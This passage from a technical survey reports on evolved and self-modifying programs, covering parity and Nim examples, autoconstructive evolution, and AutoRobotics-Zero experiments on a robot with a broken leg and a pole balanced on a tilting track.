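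On the second run, the program has six nodes and can read three bits. The new XOR compares the third bit with the result of the first XOR. After that run, the program grows by another two nodes.

| Run | Nodes | Bits | Results of the XOR nodes | Ones in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 3 |

The last XOR gives the correct answer for any number of bits. If the program is correct for *n* bits, it is also correct for *n* + 1, because the next XOR leaves the answer unchanged when the new bit is 0 and reverses it when the bit is 1. The program is correct for two bits, so it is correct for every larger number.

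The real experiments used even parity, which is the same problem with the answers reversed. The first run had to handle two bits, the second three, and so on up to 22, and fitness was the total number of wrong answers. A complete test on 22 bits alone has about 4.2 million cases. Miller reports that some evolved solutions provably work for any number of bits. An ordinary evolved formula can't do this because it has a fixed set of inputs.

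Harding, Miller and Banzhaf (2009), in *Self modifying Cartesian Genetic Programming*, also found difficult parity problems easier to solve with this method than with ordinary Cartesian genetic programming or a version that evolves reusable modules. Such comparisons depend on details such as the maximum number of nodes each version is allowed. Miller points out that an earlier comparison between the modular and ordinary versions was flawed because this limit differed between them.

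The method found general solutions to a few other mathematical problems. One program adds binary numbers of any length. Another takes only the number 1 as input and produces a sequence that provably converges to π and whose tenth value is correct to 2,048 digits. A third produces a sequence that converges to *e*. A program for the Fibonacci sequence got the first ten numbers right and, according to Miller, is probably general, though not proven to be.

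All these problems have a regular pattern, so a program can handle a larger version by repeating the same small change. A loop that reads one bit at a time would also solve parity for inputs of any length. The results therefore show that a program needs some way to extend its computation as the problem grows, but it doesn't have to rewrite itself to do so. On a classification problem with a fixed number of inputs, Miller says only that the self-modifying version did no worse than the ordinary one.

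None of these problems is a game, but perfect play in Nim depends on parity. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in every column, so the player to move is losing. Adding a heap of 1 (001) puts three ones in the last column, so the player to move can win. A parity program that grew with the number of heaps could evaluate both positions, but a formula with three inputs could not take the fourth heap into account.

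The program could be prepared in advance for an added heap. In the parity example, the program adds the same two nodes after every run, whatever happens during it. If Nim's rules changed so that whoever took the last object lost, the program would keep growing in the same way and would misjudge some positions, because nothing in it responds to a defeat.

### Evolving the variation operators

Ordinary genetic programming can respond to a defeat through selection, but its variation operators stay the same. Spector, in *Automatic Programming of Agents by Genetic Programming*, proposes evolving these operators too. In his "autoconstructive evolution", each program contains the code that makes its own children. Programs that make poor children have few successful descendants, so selection also acts indirectly on the child-making code.

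The leaping game shows how this could help or fail after a shift. Suppose two programs play identically because both use *x* + 2*v*. One makes children by replacing the 2 with a random whole number from 1 to 10, and the other by adding or subtracting 1, so they differ in how well they can adapt.

| New length of the leap | Replace with a random number from 1 to 10 | Add or subtract 1 |
|---|---|---|
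| Three ticks | Each child has a 1 in 10 chance of being correct | Each child has a 1 in 2 chance |
| Seven ticks | Each child has a 1 in 10 chance | No child can be correct; it takes at least five generations |

For the seven-tick leap, the intermediate programs score no better than the old one, so selection cannot guide the second program's descendants until they reach the answer. An operator that evolved during a series of small rule changes could therefore be a handicap after a large one.

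Spector expected evolved operators to suit their environment better, but he presents this as an aim and gives no results. One environment he had in mind was a virtual version of Quidditch, the flying game from the Harry Potter books, partly because people have few intuitions about its strategy that could bias the methods.

Eurisko's second tournament is the closest thing to a test of self-modification in a real game. Heuristics from the first year's search guided the mutations, but their contribution to the win is unknown. In 2025, Abramsky and colleagues still described systems that change the rules for changing their rules as a future goal.

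A program can also change its behaviour by storing information, without altering its code. Spector tested this in Wumpus World, a simple game in which an agent looks for gold among pits and a monster. The table gives the estimated number of programs a search must process to find a solution.

| Agents' memory | Estimated number of programs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710,000 | |
| Each agent has its own | 2,100,000 | 23% more |
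| All agents share one ("culture") | 1,386,000 | 19% fewer |

Giving each agent its own memory made the search harder, presumably because a use for it had to evolve first. The shared memory let agents benefit from what earlier ones had stored. These figures measure how hard it was to find an initial solution, so they don't show whether memory helps after a change.

### A robot whose leg fails

In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) tested evolved programs on changes that happened during a run. Their method, AutoRobotics-Zero, evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. At a random moment, all the motors in one leg stop working and the leg swings loosely. No sensor reports the failure, so the program has to detect it from how the robot moves.

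At each step, the program receives 37 readings of the robot's position and movement and returns 12 target angles for its joints. Its simple arithmetic instructions read and write numbers in memory, which persists between steps. Up to six additional evolved functions run only when one stored number is smaller than another. Programs start minimal, and mutation is twice as likely to delete an instruction as to insert one, which helps keep them short.

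The reward for each step is

*1 − 2 × |speed − 1| − change in the joint commands,*

with the speed in metres per second. A robot that walks smoothly at the target speed of 1 earns nearly 1 point per step, one that walks at half that speed earns at most 0, and one that stands still earns −1. A test lasts up to 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, and ends early if the robot falls.

Programs also had a separate score for how many steps they survived. A program could do well on this score by hardly moving the robot, so Kelly and colleagues set both scores to zero for any program that lasted more than 400 steps but earned fewer than 50 points.

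The search needed 20 runs to find a program that walked smoothly and could cope with the failure of any leg. Only runs with the additional functions succeeded. Kelly and colleagues compared the best program with two neural networks, one of which had a memory. They broke each leg in 100 tests.

| Leg that failed | Evolved program | Network without memory | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best score | Worst score | Walked without falling |
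| Back right | Kept walking | Kept walking | Fell |
| Front left | Stayed up but struggled to move forward | Fell | Fell |
| Back left or front right | Stayed up | Fell | Fell |

The evolved program clearly beat the networks, but the comparison has weaknesses. The networks were small, with 32 units per layer, and practical limits stopped their training at a million trials. After a million trials, the best evolved program had earned 570 points and the best network 360, so the evolved programs' longer search doesn't explain the whole difference. The evolved programs also had the separate score for staying up, while the networks were apparently trained on the reward alone. Networks trained with PPO, a more popular method, earned only about 100 points.

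The winning program has fewer than 40 lines, and Kelly and colleagues worked out part of how it operates. It condenses the 37 readings into a single number and compares this with two thresholds, which rise and fall in a steady rhythm. The readings affect the robot's movements only through these comparisons. If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.5, for example, readings that come to 0.3 and 0.4 have the same effect. While the robot walks normally, the results of the comparisons follow a regular pattern. A broken leg disrupts the pattern, and the researchers suspect that this disruption triggers the change in behaviour.

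The programs that Kelly and colleagues call self-modifying change the numbers in their memory and which of the additional functions run, but their instructions stay the same. This is safer than Eurisko's self-modification, since a bad value in memory can make the robot fall but can't destroy the program.

Selection had also included failures of all four legs. The test varied when a leg failed, so it shows that evolution can prepare a program for a sudden change of a familiar kind, but not how the program would perform with a different fault, such as a jammed motor.

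### A pole on a tilting track

To study adaptation more closely, Kelly and colleagues used a simpler task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They changed three things during a test: the track could tilt by up to 15 degrees, the strength of the pushes could halve or double, and the friction in the joint could increase. Some changes were sudden and others gradual. The maximum score was about 1,000, and a score of 800 meant the pole had stayed up until the changes were over.

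One evolved program has only four instructions:

```
s0   = a × s2 + last push
s1   = s0 + s1 + b × last push + V · readings
s2   = s0 + c × s1
push = s0 + W · readings
```

The program stores *s0*, *s1* and *s2* between steps. The constants are *a* = −0.549, *b* = −0.673 and *c* = 0.082. *V* and *W* each contain four weights, one for each reading. The dot means multiplying each reading by its weight and adding the results. The weights for the pole's angle are −0.742 in *V* and 0.365 in *W*.

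Suppose the stored values and the last push start at zero, the angle reading stays at 0.1, and the other three readings are zero. The program then returns these pushes:

| Step | s0 | s1 | s2 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.074 | −0.006 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.040 | −0.133 | 0.029 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.060 | −0.198 | 0.044 | 0.097 |

The reading is the same each time, but the push becomes stronger because it also depends on past readings and pushes. A program without memory would return 0.037 at every step. Memory matters when the track tilts, because the program measures the pole's angle relative to the cart and receives no direct information about which angle is now upright. Kelly and colleagues describe the program as a generalised PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

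Programs evolved on an unchanging task did not adapt when changes were introduced. Programs evolved with these changes included in selection scored close to 1,000 on every sudden change, clearly better than neural networks with memory. On gradual changes, the best network did at least as well as the evolved programs, and better when the track tilted.

An additional experiment suggests that success did not always depend on changing during the run. Kelly and colleagues evolved programs whose memory was wiped at every step, so they could not learn during a test. As expected, these programs failed when all three conditions changed gradually at the same time. To the researchers' surprise, some succeeded on the tasks with sudden changes, where evolved programs had their clearest advantage over the networks. A single fixed response was evidently good enough for those tasks, so the advantage is weak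 evidence for adaptation.

The most relevant test of generalisation used changes that the programs had not been exposed to before. During selection, the track, the strength of the pushes and the friction stayed constant. The researchers did, however, hide the positions of the cart and pole, leaving only their speeds, and add drifting noise to the pushes. This noise could exceed the program's strongest push.

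Programs that evolved under these conditions averaged at least 700 in every gradual-change task, although all the changes were new to them. Neural networks with memory, trained the same way, did not adapt to every change. One likely reason for the programs' success is that they received only speeds and had to keep a running estimate of positions, so evolution favoured programs that used their memory. The noise also made it risky to assume that a push would always have the same effect.

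This is the best evidence here that a program can adapt during a run to changes that were absent when it evolved. Kelly and colleagues call the result preliminary, and 700 is below the 800 they treat as sufficient elsewhere. They tested only the best program from each of the five most successful of ten evolutionary runs, so a typical run might do worse, and they used only one simple task. They did not try the equivalent experiment with the walking robot, which would be to evolve a controller with hidden readings and noisy motors and then break one of the robot's legs for the first time.
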